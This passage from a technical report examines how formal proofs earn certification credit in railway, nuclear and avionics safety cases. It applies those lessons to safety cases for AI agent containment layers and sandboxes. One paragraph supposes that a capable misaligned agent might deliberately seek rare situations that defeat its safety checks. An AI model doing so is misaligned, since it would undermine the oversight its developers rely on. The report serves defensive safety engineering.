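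None of these studies can show how much proofs improve reliability overall. Fonseca and colleagues refuse to compare total bug counts for verified and unverified systems because their three prototypes were much smaller and had far fewer users. They also can't know how many bugs they missed. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that the fair comparison is with other techniques given the same resources. This is a good objection, and none of these studies made that comparison. The Csmith study comes closest to a controlled comparison because it tested every compiler with the same kind of random program, but those programs don't look much like the ones people write. Kobeissi's findings prove that deployed libraries contain false lemmas and unchecked proofs, but not that these are common.

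Studies of failures also leave out the bugs that proofs prevented. While verifying its implementation of ML-DSA, a digital signature standard, Apple found a missing step that could cause incorrect output in rare cases. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that conventional testing would probably have missed it, and that Apple fixed it before release. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes AI-written proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and reports that the work uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

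Rushby (2007), in *What Use is Verified Software?*, explains why trying to prove even a minor property can be useful. A proof has to cover every possible run of the program, so a failed attempt can draw attention to a situation that neither the developers nor the testers had thought of. He is less sure how much credit a successful proof of a minor property deserves.

### A reviewer's checklist

Rushby's 2009 paper describes three hazards to formal verification. The requirements may be wrong, engineers may formalize them incorrectly or incompletely, or the proof tool may accept a false theorem. Rushby thinks wrong requirements cause most failures of safety-critical systems, but he treats them as a flaw in the whole safety case rather than in the proof. Of the remaining hazards, he worries most about incorrect formalization, then about incomplete formalization. He worries much less about faulty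 proof tools and suggests giving them only about a tenth of the total allowance for error. He knew of no case in which a major verification system had accepted a false theorem that was then used in a larger project.

The cases above mostly support this ranking, as long as "proof tool" means the core that checks the logic. The scripts and settings around that core have a worse record, and a reviewer should examine them separately. Rushby also has no separate entry for physical effects such as timing. With those additions, a reviewer of a proven subclaim could work through the following checks:

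1. Read the theorem together with every axiom and definition it depends on. Some verification systems, such as PVS, can list these automatically.
2. Try the specification on examples with known answers, and try to prove things that ought to follow from it. Decompressing a zero would have exposed the wrong formula in libcrux.
3. Remove a safeguard from the code and run the verification again. If it still passes, the specification doesn't require that safeguard.
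4. For every assumption that one component makes about another, find the proof or test that supports it.
5. Run all the proofs from a clean copy with nothing skipped, and compare the result with what the documentation claims.
6. Give the tools a false statement to prove, and in a separate run stop the prover halfway. Both runs should end with a clear error.
7. Test the unproven code at the boundary on its own, with lost, duplicated and oversized messages, failed disk writes, and every type of machine it will run on. A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built for such tests, along with checks of the specification and tools, detected 13 of their 16 bugs.
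8. Find out what happens when a counter, a message or the memory reaches its limit.
9. List the physical effects that the model leaves out and measure the important ones on the actual hardware. Repeat the measurements when the hardware changes.
10. Test the complete system as thoroughly as if there were no proof. In Rushby's view, any failure at this last stage calls the whole system's assurance into question, so the developer has to find out why the earlier evidence missed it as well as fix the bug.

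## The weight of proofs in railway and nuclear safety cases

Railway and nuclear regulators have assessed formal proofs about safety software since the late 1980s. They give a proof certification credit when they accept it as meeting a requirement that would otherwise need other evidence. They have mostly given this credit to proofs that replace tests on small pieces of code. Assessors have still required tests of the complete system and checks by people who didn't build it.

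### Formal proof in the European railway standards

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standardization, publishes the standards for railway signalling. EN 50129 covers the safety case, which must include evidence of quality and safety management and a technical argument for the design. EN 50128 covered the software until CENELEC replaced it with EN 50716 in November 2023. ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024), the Slovak edition of EN 50716, gives 30 October 2026 as the date when EN 50128 lapses.

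Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. LDRA, which sells software testing tools, explains that engineers set a tolerable rate for each hazard, work out how often the function that guards against it may fail, and look up the level in a table. SIL 4, the level for preventing collisions, allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Tests can't confirm such a low rate. Adelard points out that even a SIL 2 system might fail only about once a century, so testers would be unlikely to find the bug that causes the failure. CENELEC therefore prescribes techniques for each level instead of asking developers to measure how often their software fails.

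CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), which is the text of EN 50716, gives these ratings:

| Technique | Basic Integrity (below SIL 1) | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof of a component | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Dynamic analysis and testing of a component | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
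| Measuring how much of the code the tests cover | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence in the software architecture | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the alternative. The standard also lists approved combinations of techniques. If a developer uses one of these, the assessor must accept the choice and can question only whether the developer applied the techniques correctly. At SIL 3 and 4, the two approved combinations both include dynamic testing and test coverage, along with either formal proof or static analysis, so a proof can replace static analysis but not testing. At SIL 1 and 2, no approved combination includes formal proof, so a developer who wants credit for a proof has to persuade the assessor.

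Some accounts overstate how strongly the standards recommend proof. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) states that EN 50128 made formal methods mandatory at the highest levels and that EN 50716 confirms its recommendations. But the rating in EN 50716 is "highly recommended". *Build Railway Applications to EN 50716 with Model-Based Design* (Abu-Alqumsan and Erkkinen) states that formal methods now have this rating at all four levels. That is true only of the table on modelling, where ten techniques have the rating and a developer has to choose just one, which could be a data flow diagram.

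### Refinement and proof on Paris Metro line 14

Paris Metro line 14 opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport International wrote the line's safety-critical software for RATP, the city's transport operator, using the B method devised by Jean-Raymond Abrial. Engineers who use B start with an abstract specification and turn it into code in small steps, proving at each step that the new version refines the previous one. The PocketFlow proof also used refinement, but for code that already existed.

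In a simplified example, a track has blocks numbered 1 to *N*, and the software keeps a set of the occupied ones. A train is in block *p*, and the software has to choose *t*, the last block the train may enter.

1. The specification allows any *t* from *p* to *N*, as long as no block from *p* + 1 to *t* is occupied.
2. The first refinement chooses the largest such *t*, so that the train doesn't wait unnecessarily.
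3. The implementation stores the occupied blocks in an array. It starts with *t* = *p* and adds one to *t* for as long as *t* is below *N* and the next block is free.

For each step, a tool generates proof obligations, statements the engineers must prove. In step 3 they must show that the array always matches the set and that, throughout the loop, no block from *p* + 1 to *t* is occupied. The second condition is true at the start because there are no such blocks yet, and it stays true because *t* rises only when the next block is free. The loop ends because *N* − *t* gets smaller each time. When it ends, either *t* is *N* or the next block is occupied, so *t* is the largest permitted value. Another tool then translates the final version into the programming language Ada.

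The line 14 software had about 115,000 lines of B in 1,150 components. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) reports that the engineers proved all 27,800 obligations. The tools proved more than 90 per cent of them automatically, according to ter Beek and colleagues, and people had to work on about 8 per cent.

In return, Matra dropped unit tests, which check each small piece of code separately. Boulanger and Gallardo write that Matra also dropped integration tests, leaving only functional tests, whereas ter Beek and colleagues say that it kept the integration tests. Either way, the proofs replaced more testing than the approved combinations in EN 50716 would automatically allow today, because the standard makes dynamic testing of components mandatory at SIL 3 and 4.

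Proofs can also save money. Siemens used the same approach for New York's Canarsie line, and its engineers concluded that the whole development, including certification, had cost less than a conventional one.

### The operator's own tests

RATP didn't rely on Matra's proofs alone. Its policy was to validate safety software a second time, using different methods from the supplier's. Its team built a separate model of each safety function and used the models to work out the correct result for each test. They then ran more than 5,000 tests on equipment connected to a simulated line.

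Boulanger and Gallardo report that this work produced 400 criticisms of the specifications and revealed 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, counted over three versions in three applications. The developers corrected every safety-critical anomaly before releasing the latest version.

These figures seem to conflict with the claim, often made by supporters of B, that nobody found a bug in the line 14 software after the proofs, but both could be true. RATP's team worked alongside the developers, and Boulanger and Gallardo don't say how many of the anomalies were in code that Matra had already proved. Matra and RATP may also have counted differently. If the code exactly followed a wrong specification, Matra could call it correct while RATP recorded an anomaly. The 400 criticisms suggest that the specifications badly needed a second reader.

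RATP also checked the data. The proven code was generic, and separate files described the track layout and the trains. The proof assumed that these files had certain properties. RATP built a tool that reconstructed the track description from the data in the equipment, so that engineers could compare it with the original. This comparison alone revealed a great many errors. Siemens later tested another tool, ProB, for checking the properties of such data. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* describes how Siemens required ProB to be validated before it could replace the existing method. A containment layer that reads its allowlist from a file needs the same kind of check.

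The line's good operating record is consistent with SIL 4 but too short to confirm it. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) claims more than 25 years of reliability, though the company sells Atelier B, the tool used for the proofs. Twenty-five years is about 219,000 hours, so even a hundred computers running all that time without a dangerous failure would have accumulated only about 22 million hours. The SIL 4 limit is one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

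### The assumptions behind the Flushing line proof

The proofs for line 14 showed that the code met its specification. They didn't show that trains can't collide if every computer follows its specification. Between 2011 and 2013, CLEARSY worked on a proof of that larger claim for New York's Flushing line, where Thales was installing a control system that links trains and trackside computers by radio. CLEARSY's *System level formal (proof based) verification for the cbtc* lists the three proven properties: trains can't collide, derail over an unlocked switch, or go too fast.

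The main idea of the proof, as Sabatier and Burdy (2013) explain in *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification*, is that each train always has a protection zone, a stretch of track in which it could stop using its own brakes. Zones never overlap, and they contain no obstacles or unlocked switches. The proof shows that this stays true whenever a zone grows, shrinks or moves, so no two trains can meet.

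The proof needed many facts about brakes, signals, drivers and software. CLEARSY listed them all in plain English in a "book of assumptions", along with who could confirm each one and how. About half the effort went into working out the argument with the designers in ordinary language. Modelling and proof in B took a third, and writing and proofreading took the rest.

Sabatier and Burdy use a simplified example to show how such assumptions can fail. When a controller cancels a train's route, the signal turns red, and the switches beyond it unlock after a delay. The argument that this is safe assumes that the driver can see the signal until the train reaches it, and that the track equipment detects the train as soon as it passes the signal. In reality, the driver loses sight of the signal slightly before reaching it, and the equipment detects the train slightly after it passes. A train could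 stop between these two points, where the driver wouldn't see the red signal and the equipment wouldn't yet have detected the train. The switches ahead could then unlock.

The proof also assumed that a distance-measuring wheel with brakes but no motor never turns faster than the train is moving. This can physically happen if the train slows sharply on a slippery rail and a fast-turning axle keeps spinning, but the project judged that case unrealistic and kept the assumption. Anyone who reads the book can see this judgement and disagree with it.

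The proof didn't cover the software code or the circuits of the interlocking, the older system that controls switches and signals. Sabatier and Burdy write that the project still needed a risk analysis, process audits and a study of equipment failures. They add that the standards usually treat formal methods as a software technique, so it was less clear what credit a proof about a whole railway should be given.

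The main benefit of the Flushing line proof may have been that engineers could recheck its assumptions whenever the system changed. CLEARSY's *New York City Metro* (2020) reports that Battelle, the line's independent safety assessor, later chose CLEARSY to work on another New York line. Ter Beek and colleagues write that CLEARSY reused much of the Flushing model in a second New York project, which substantially reduced the work.

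### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, which started up in 1995, was the first British nuclear power station to use a computer-based system as its main protection against a major accident. This primary protection system, which has about 100,000 lines of code, compares measurements such as neutron levels with fixed limits and shuts the reactor down if necessary. Four separate channels take measurements and vote, and two votes are enough to trigger a shutdown. Voting protects against a broken sensor or computer, but not against a software bug that affects all four channels in the same way.

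Sizewell B has a simpler, hardwired secondary system with no software alongside its software-based one. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* outlines this layout. The regulator could stop the project if the evidence for the software was too weak. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister told Parliament in 1991 that inspectors would not consent to operating the software until Nuclear Electric, the operator, had made an acceptable safety case.

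The safety case claimed that the primary system's probability of failure on demand was no worse than 1 in 1,000. This claim is modest enough to check by testing. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing *n* independent, realistic tests would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 1 per cent after about 4,600 tests. Supporting a claim of 1 in a million would take about 4.6 million such tests.

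The secondary system made such a modest claim acceptable. If it also fails once in 1,000 demands, and the two systems fail independently, both would fail once in a million demands. Independence is plausible because a hardwired system can't contain the same software bug. It isn't certain, though, since the designers of both systems could have made the same mistake about which conditions are dangerous.

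Static analysis was one part of the evidence, alongside engineering reviews, the supplier's own tests and further tests with simulated plant conditions. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes how a separate team analysed the code after the supplier, Westinghouse, had written it. The team used MALPAS, a set of tools that turns code into a mathematical description and compares it with a specification. Nuclear Electric's engineers also developed a way to show that the contents of the memory chips matched the source code, so that the safety case didn't have to rely on the compiler.

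Engineers still use this approach. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports plans to analyse the protection software for two new British reactors with MALPAS. The formal proof would be the largest yet completed with the tool.

### Darlington

Each reactor at Darlington, in Ontario, has two independent shutdown systems. One drops rods into the reactor and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Both relied on software, so Darlington had no hardwired backup like the one at Sizewell B. Different teams wrote the two programs.

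By the late 1980s the plant was close to starting up, but the Canadian regulator wasn't satisfied that the software was safe. On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, it asked for a mathematical comparison of the code with its requirements. One group wrote the requirements as tables, with a row or column for every possible condition and an entry for what the software must do. A second group worked from the code and wrote tables of what each part did. A third group then showed, by hand, that the two sets of tables agreed.

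The regulator allowed the plant to operate in 1990 but judged the code too hard to maintain and required the operator to rewrite it. The comparison counted as evidence for only one version of the programs. Any later change would have meant repeating part of that slow manual work on code that nobody had designed to be checked this way. Even with modern proof tools, a regulator has to decide how much of the evidence remains valid after each change.

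### How the British nuclear regulator treats software

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks for two argument legs when safety depends on software, an approach that grew out of Sizewell B. The first leg is production excellence, which means evidence that the developer followed recognised standards, managed quality well and tested every function. The second is independent confidence-building measures, in which people independent of the supplier examine the finished software and assess the test programme. If the first leg has weaknesses, the operator must also find measures that compensate for them.

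A proof can belong to either leg, depending on who produces it. A developer's proof about its own code is part of production excellence. If an outside team writes its own specification and proves that the finished code meets it, that proof is a confidence-building measure. An outside team that only reruns the developer's proof adds much less confidence, because any mistake in the specification remains.

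EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, does more analysis on more important systems. *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace*, published by the tool's vendor, MathWorks, says that EDF typically uses one program to look for bugs in Class 2 software. For Class 1, the more important category, it adds a second program that proves the absence of run-time errors, such as division by zero. This is a narrow property, because software without such errors could still shut a reactor down too late.

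ONR also doesn't normally accept a claim that a single computer-based safety system has a probability of failure on demand below about 1 in 10,000. The reactor design later chosen for Hinkley Point C relied heavily on two computer-based systems, and in 2009 British regulators questioned the reliability claimed for them. The designers reduced their claims and added a safety system without computers.

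Even if a proof shows that the code matches its specification perfectly, the specification may leave out a dangerous condition. Nobody knows how to show convincingly that the probability of such an omission is below 1 in 10,000.

Railway assessors are more generous than nuclear ones. They accept SIL 4 software largely because the developer used the prescribed techniques, although no test or operating record could confirm that it meets the required failure rate. The nuclear position seems easier to defend, but it is practical only when a second system can provide part of the protection.

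### What made credit possible

In all these cases, engineers knew in advance what the software should do. The Darlington teams could write out the complete behaviour of a shutdown program in tables because the program had one job and its inputs were measurements. An AI agent has no such fixed job, although a containment layer does. EN 50716 advises against AI at SIL 1 to 4, so a developer who uses it has to justify the choice. CENELEC's (2026) draft amendment keeps this advice for now because there are no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying AI systems.

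Trains and reactors also have a known safe state. A train can stop and a reactor can shut down, although the reactor still needs cooling afterwards. Designers could therefore make the software stop the train or shut down the reactor whenever it could not confirm that continuing was safe, and the proof only had to show that it did so. A containment layer can similarly block an agent's action, which is usually safe, but an agent has no single state that is safe for every task, because stopping halfway can do damage.

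Independent assessors could block these projects. RATP could refuse Matra's software, and the inspectors at Sizewell B could keep the reactor shut. Outside reviewers of frontier AI have less power. METR can criticise a developer's risk report, and the assessors who signed agreements with OpenAI can examine its systems, but neither can withhold consent for a model as a nuclear regulator can for a reactor.

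Stable hazards may be the hardest condition to reproduce in AI safety cases. Trains collide for the same reasons as they did in 1998, so an assumption that engineers checked then is often still valid. On the Flushing line, the engineers could dismiss the spinning axle because a wet rail would create the one situation that misleads the computer only by chance. A capable misaligned agent might search for such a situation, and its successor might find others that it missed. Engineers writing an AI safety case therefore can't dismiss an unlikely combination of events if the agent could bring it about on purpose.

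## Credit for formal methods in avionics software

Aviation has more detailed rules than the railway or nuclear industries about when a proof can replace a test. The main standard for software on commercial aircraft is DO-178C, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued both in late 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised them in 2013 as an acceptable way to comply with its regulations.

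DO-178C lists objectives, such as showing that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. Developers must provide evidence for each objective, and a proof earns credit only for the objectives it meets.

### Objectives and design assurance levels

Engineers first assess what would happen to the aircraft and the people on board if the software failed. The worst outcome determines the software's design assurance level:

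| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code the tests must exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

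Many of the objectives concern the stages in which developers turn system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, then into source code and finally into the executable program. At each stage, developers must show that the new version complies with the previous one. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, give "the program is never in error state E1" as an example of a high-level requirement. A low-level requirement might specify which outputs one function computes from which inputs.

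Projects can spend up to seven times more on verification than on other development activities, according to a NASA document cited by Moy and Ledinot. Under the previous standard, DO-178B, a developer could add a proof to the required tests but had to negotiate with the authorities to drop any of those tests.

### How a proof earns credit

DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. The model must have an exact mathematical meaning, and it can be a set of requirements, a design or the source code itself. A developer who wants credit for a proof has to do six things:

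1. **Choose the objectives.** The developer's plan states which objectives the proof will meet and which ones tests and reviews will meet. DO-333 allows anything from a few objectives to most of those for verification.
2. **Justify the method.** The analysis has to be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not. It may raise false alarms.
3. **Justify the model.** Someone has to check that each formula means the same as the requirement it came from, and that the model represents the software accurately enough for the property in question.
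4. **Justify every assumption.** If a proof assumes that a sensor reports values between 0 and 500, the developer needs evidence for that range.
5. **Qualify the tools**, which means showing that each tool is reliable enough for the checks it replaces.
6. **Replace the coverage measurement.** Developers normally measure how much of the code their tests exercise. A proof doesn't run the code, so they need another way to find what that measurement would have found.

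A companion document, DO-330, covers the fifth step. It sets five levels of tool qualification according to the harm a faulty tool could do. The strictest level applies to a tool that writes Level A code, because a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the aircraft's software. A proof tool can only miss an existing error, so it usually needs the lowest level. For Level A and B software, it needs the next level up if the developer also uses its results to skip some other check.

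At the lowest level, the developer mainly has to state what the tool must do and test that it does so. The tests should also cover failures of the tool. IronFleet's build tool, which reported success when the prover crashed, would have failed such a test.

### Replacing test coverage

Measuring coverage can reveal gaps in the tests, missing requirements, and code that no requirement calls for. DO-333 replaces this measurement with four activities.

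Suppose a function limits a pitch command, the angle at which the autopilot wants to point the aircraft's nose, to between −10 and 20 degrees. An engineer writes three cases for an input *x*:

- If *x* < −10, the output is −10.
- If −10 < *x* ≤ 20, the output is *x*.
- If *x* > 20, the output is 20.

No case covers an input of exactly −10. The function could return 90 degrees for that input, and a proof that the code meets all three cases would still be valid. The four activities look for this kind of problem:

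- **Cover:** the developer confirms that every requirement has a proof or a test, and that every assumption behind the proofs has a justification.
- **Complete:** the developer checks that the cases include every possible input without overlapping, and that each case specifies every output. This finds the missing −10. It doesn't find a requirement nobody thought of, for example that the command should never jump suddenly.
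- **Dataflow:** the developer shows that each output depends only on the inputs it should depend on. If the function also read a setting left over from a laboratory test, this check would find it.
- **Extraneous:** the developer looks for code that corresponds to no requirement, including code that can never run.

DO-333 doesn't accept formal analysis for the last activity. Moy and Ledinot explain that a practical tool would have to miss some of this code, because one that missed nothing would raise too many false alarms. DO-178C doesn't allow tools that miss things, so people have to review the code. The other three activities make the review easier, since reviewers then have mainly unreachable code to look for.

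These activities would also have helped with some of the failures described earlier. Comparing the data the code changes with the data the specification covers should have exposed the gap in PocketFlow's specification. In IronFleet, a reviewer looking for extraneous code would have found the code for ignoring duplicate requests and had to ask whether it was unnecessary or a requirement was missing.

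### What still needs tests

Most proofs are about source code, but the aircraft runs the executable program. The developer therefore has to show that the compiler preserved what the proof established. Moy and Ledinot write that developers rarely qualify the compiler, because of the effort. Developers normally restrict the programming language, choose compiler settings that keep the program's structure recognisable, and examine any compiled code that they can't trace to the source.

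Even then, tests on the aircraft's actual computer are necessary. A proof about source code doesn't show that the program starts correctly on that computer, handles interruptions from other devices or exchanges data with real sensors. The main possibilities are:

| What the developer has to show | Can a proof do it? | Other evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-level requirements comply with system requirements | Yes, if both are formal | Review of the formulas |
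| Source code complies with low-level requirements | Yes | Justified assumptions |
| The program has no run-time errors | Yes | Evidence about input ranges |
| The executable complies with its requirements | Partly | Analysis of the compiled code; tests |
| The executable works with the target computer | Only for some properties | Tests on that computer |
| No code lacks a requirement | No | Review |

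Airbus uses formal tools on the executable to analyze the longest time a program can take on the target computer and the most stack memory it can use there. Tests are poor at finding these worst cases because they may never include the combination of inputs that causes them.

### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus has replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A400M military transport and on the A380 and A350 airliners. It calls the technique unit proof and uses it for parts of the critical software, to show that each function meets its low-level requirements. The work has three steps:

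1. During detailed design, an engineer writes the requirements for each function as preconditions and postconditions, and states which inputs each output may depend on.
2. An engineer writes the function in C.
3. A proof tool works out how data moves through the C code, and the engineer compares this with the design. The tool then tries to prove that the code meets its postconditions, and the engineer analyses the results.

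Airbus still writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it tests how the functions work together, including their timing and their interaction with the hardware. Airbus began using unit proof under DO-178B, so it had to get the certification authorities to accept it as an alternative method. DO-178C and DO-333 now fully support unit proof.

Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even counting the added analysis of compiled code, but they don't say how much less. They attribute the saving particularly to maintenance. Engineers can rerun the proofs automatically after a change, but they might have to redesign many of the tests.

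The article gives better figures for Dassault-Aviation, which has used formal tools experimentally since 2004 on flight control software for its Falcon business jets. The tools check that the software is robust, meaning it keeps working properly when its inputs are abnormal. Each unit of software averages about 50,000 lines of C, and engineers check a few hundred assertions, mostly that a number stays within some range. One tool proves about 85 per cent of them by calculating ranges, and automated theorem provers deal with the rest.

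Setting this up takes an expert about a month, roughly as long as the manual analysis it replaces, so Dassault saves no time on the first release. It saves about a person-month on each later release, until a major change to the algorithms requires adjusting the analysis.

The proof usefully replaced an argument that engineers had worked out by hand. It didn't really save on tests, because Dassault had never tested these internal assertions, judging such tests too costly and inconclusive. For AI safety cases, which also rely heavily on expert judgement, replacing a manual argument may be a more relevant comparison than replacing tests.

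The evidence comes largely from people with a stake in formal methods. The article's five authors include employees of Airbus, Dassault and AdaCore, which sells proof tools. The slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) list one author, Hervé Delseny of Airbus, as a member of the group that drafted DO-333. Still, Airbus had a commercial reason to drop unit proof if it cost more than testing.

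### NASA's case studies

DO-333 specifies what developers must show but gives few examples of acceptable evidence. In 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce some. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller apply three kinds of formal analysis to a two-channel flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's actual state with the desired one and computes the pitch and roll commands needed to correct the difference.

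The three techniques are suited to different questions:

- **Theorem proving** establishes a statement by logical steps that a computer checks. An engineer could use it to prove that the two channels stay coordinated however long their messages take, within a stated limit.
- **Model checking** examines every state that a model can reach. It suits the logic that switches between modes, for instance to confirm that the system never tries to hold a heading and follow a radio beam at the same time.
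- **Abstract interpretation** calculates with ranges of values instead of single values. If *x* is between 0 and 10, then 2*x* + 1 is between 1 and 21, so using it as a position in a list of 30 entries is safe. The method can be too cautious. It may calculate that *x* − *x* lies between −10 and 10 because it has lost track of the fact that both numbers are the same, and then raise a false alarm.

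Cofer and Miller focus on the evidence a developer could submit for the verification objectives in DO-178C. They did not attempt a complete certification, so their studies are best read as worked examples. The studies can't show how much of this evidence a certification authority would accept for a real aircraft.

NASA later funded similar exercises on tool qualification. NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC* describes how Rockwell Collins simulated the qualification of Kind 2, the model checker from the inspection rover study, between 2014 and 2016. NASA's *DO 330 case studies KT* describes Kestrel Technology's simulated qualification, over the same period, of the model checker Java PathFinder and of CodeHawk, which uses abstract interpretation.

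Model checkers are large programs that change often, so they are awkward to qualify. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated whether a developer could qualify a small proof checker instead. The model checker produces a certificate along with its answer, and the proof checker checks the certificate. For the program that limits an agent to 300 messages, the certificate could be the statement "*n* = *c* and *c* ≤ 300", and the proof checker would only have to confirm the induction. Finding the statement can be hard, but a fault in the model checker does no harm if the proof checker rejects bad certificates.

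Using a qualified proof checker is especially attractive when AI writes the proofs, because nobody could qualify a language model in the usual way, and the checker would make doing so unnecessary.

### Is compliance an argument for safety?

*Formal Methods and DO 178C* (Cofer, 2012) defines certification as legal recognition that a product, service, organisation or person complies with the requirements. A critic can reply that a developer could meet all 71 objectives in DO-178C without explaining why this makes the aircraft safe.

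DO-178C allows alternative methods if the developer explains why they will satisfy its objectives. Rushby points out that this is difficult because the standard doesn't give an explicit rationale for its own methods. For example, nobody could have designed a substitute for measuring test coverage without working out what the measurement was supposed to find.

Defenders of the standard reply that it contains an implicit argument, which must have informed the committee's discussions and which others can reconstruct. Michael Holloway of NASA has done this for DO-178C. Rushby works through one part in detail, the review of the high-level requirements. He suggests that the review is meant to establish that these requirements correctly represent the system requirements. Two objectives directly support this by requiring that nothing is missing or wrong and that nothing is unnecessary.

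The same part of DO-178C has five more objectives, whose purpose is less obvious. One is that the high-level requirements must be verifiable. Requirements can be verifiable and still be wrong, so this objective doesn't support the main claim directly. Rushby interprets it as a way to increase confidence that people carried out the main checks properly.

The reconstruction partly answers the objection by giving a developer something to compare a new method with, but the argument it recovers is about correctness. Its top claim is that the executable meets the system requirements. Other engineers, using other standards, assess whether those requirements are safe.

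The accident record shows why this distinction matters. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that since DO-178B came out in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. Rushby adds that faulty requirements had contributed to some serious incidents. The worst case came in 2018 and 2019, when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, so a proof of the code against those requirements would have succeeded.

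The good record on implementation is also weak evidence about proofs, because developers achieved it almost entirely with tests and reviews. The record may become less relevant as aircraft change. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, warns that aircraft systems increasingly interact with one another and with air traffic systems, which creates new difficulties for certification.

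NASA expected developers to need guidance beyond DO-333. In the late 2010s, a group with members from the FAA, NASA and industry addressed the missing rationale by trying to reduce certification to three "overarching properties". The developer must correctly understand what the system should do, the system must do that under foreseeable conditions, and anything extra in it must do no unacceptable harm. The developer must then argue that each property holds. This proposal is much closer to a safety case, and it leaves more to the reviewer's judgement.

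### What an AI safety case could copy

Authors of AI safety cases could adopt the practice of giving credit objective by objective. "The containment layer is formally verified" is too vague to assess. A reviewer could instead require separate evidence that:

- the formal policy means the same as the written one;
- the layer's source code complies with the formal policy;
- the running program behaves like the source code;
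- every part of the layer corresponds to a requirement;
- every outside effect goes through the layer.

At most, a proof like PocketFlow's would earn full credit for the second objective and some credit for the third if a trustworthy tool had generated the running program. The developer would need reviews and tests for the rest. Reviewers could also require more independent checks where the possible harm is greater, as DO-178C does.

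AI safety cases should also adopt DO-333's rule that developers must justify the assumptions behind a formal analysis to get credit for it. The rule applies to every developer seeking that credit, whereas the engineers on New York's Flushing line compiled their book of assumptions as part of one project's method. A safety case for a sandbox could follow the same rule, giving no credit for a proof about the sandbox layer until someone supplies evidence that the agent's machine has no other route to the network.

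Software teams could adopt both practices now, at least for containment layers, because neither requires a new kind of mathematics. Agreeing on the objectives would be harder, because the committees behind DO-178C could draw on decades of experience with aircraft software, and there is no comparable experience with AI.

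## Proofs about neural networks as certification evidence

DO-178C expects engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement. They can't do this with a neural network, because its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of parameters learned in training. But if the network is small, they can sometimes prove that every input in a certain range leads to an acceptable output. Researchers have done this most often with an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

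### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that the table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. The final 45 networks together needed less than 3 megabytes.

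There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, and the two speeds. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

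Engineers can check every entry in a table because the number of entries is finite. A network also produces outputs for all the inputs between those entries, and some of those outputs may be wrong. Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a wrong output between the samples.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues built a solver called Reluplex to check every input in a region at once. They used it on ten properties. One of them says that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". The exact condition is that for every input with

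1500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*(own) ≥ 980 and *v*(int) ≥ 960,

the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five. Here *ρ* is the distance in feet, and *θ* is the intruder's direction in radians, with zero meaning straight ahead. The relative heading *ψ* is also in radians, so a value near 3.14 means that the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. The speeds are in feet per second.

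Reluplex searched for an input that met these conditions and still gave "clear of conflict" the lowest score. It found none for any of the 42 networks to which the property applied, and the search took just under eight hours in total.

Six of the ten properties held for every network tested. The solver proved another for 41 of 45 networks and ran out of time on the rest. It also ran out of time on a property that covered almost the whole range of inputs. The other two properties were false. For one, the solver found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers said retraining would address the problem.

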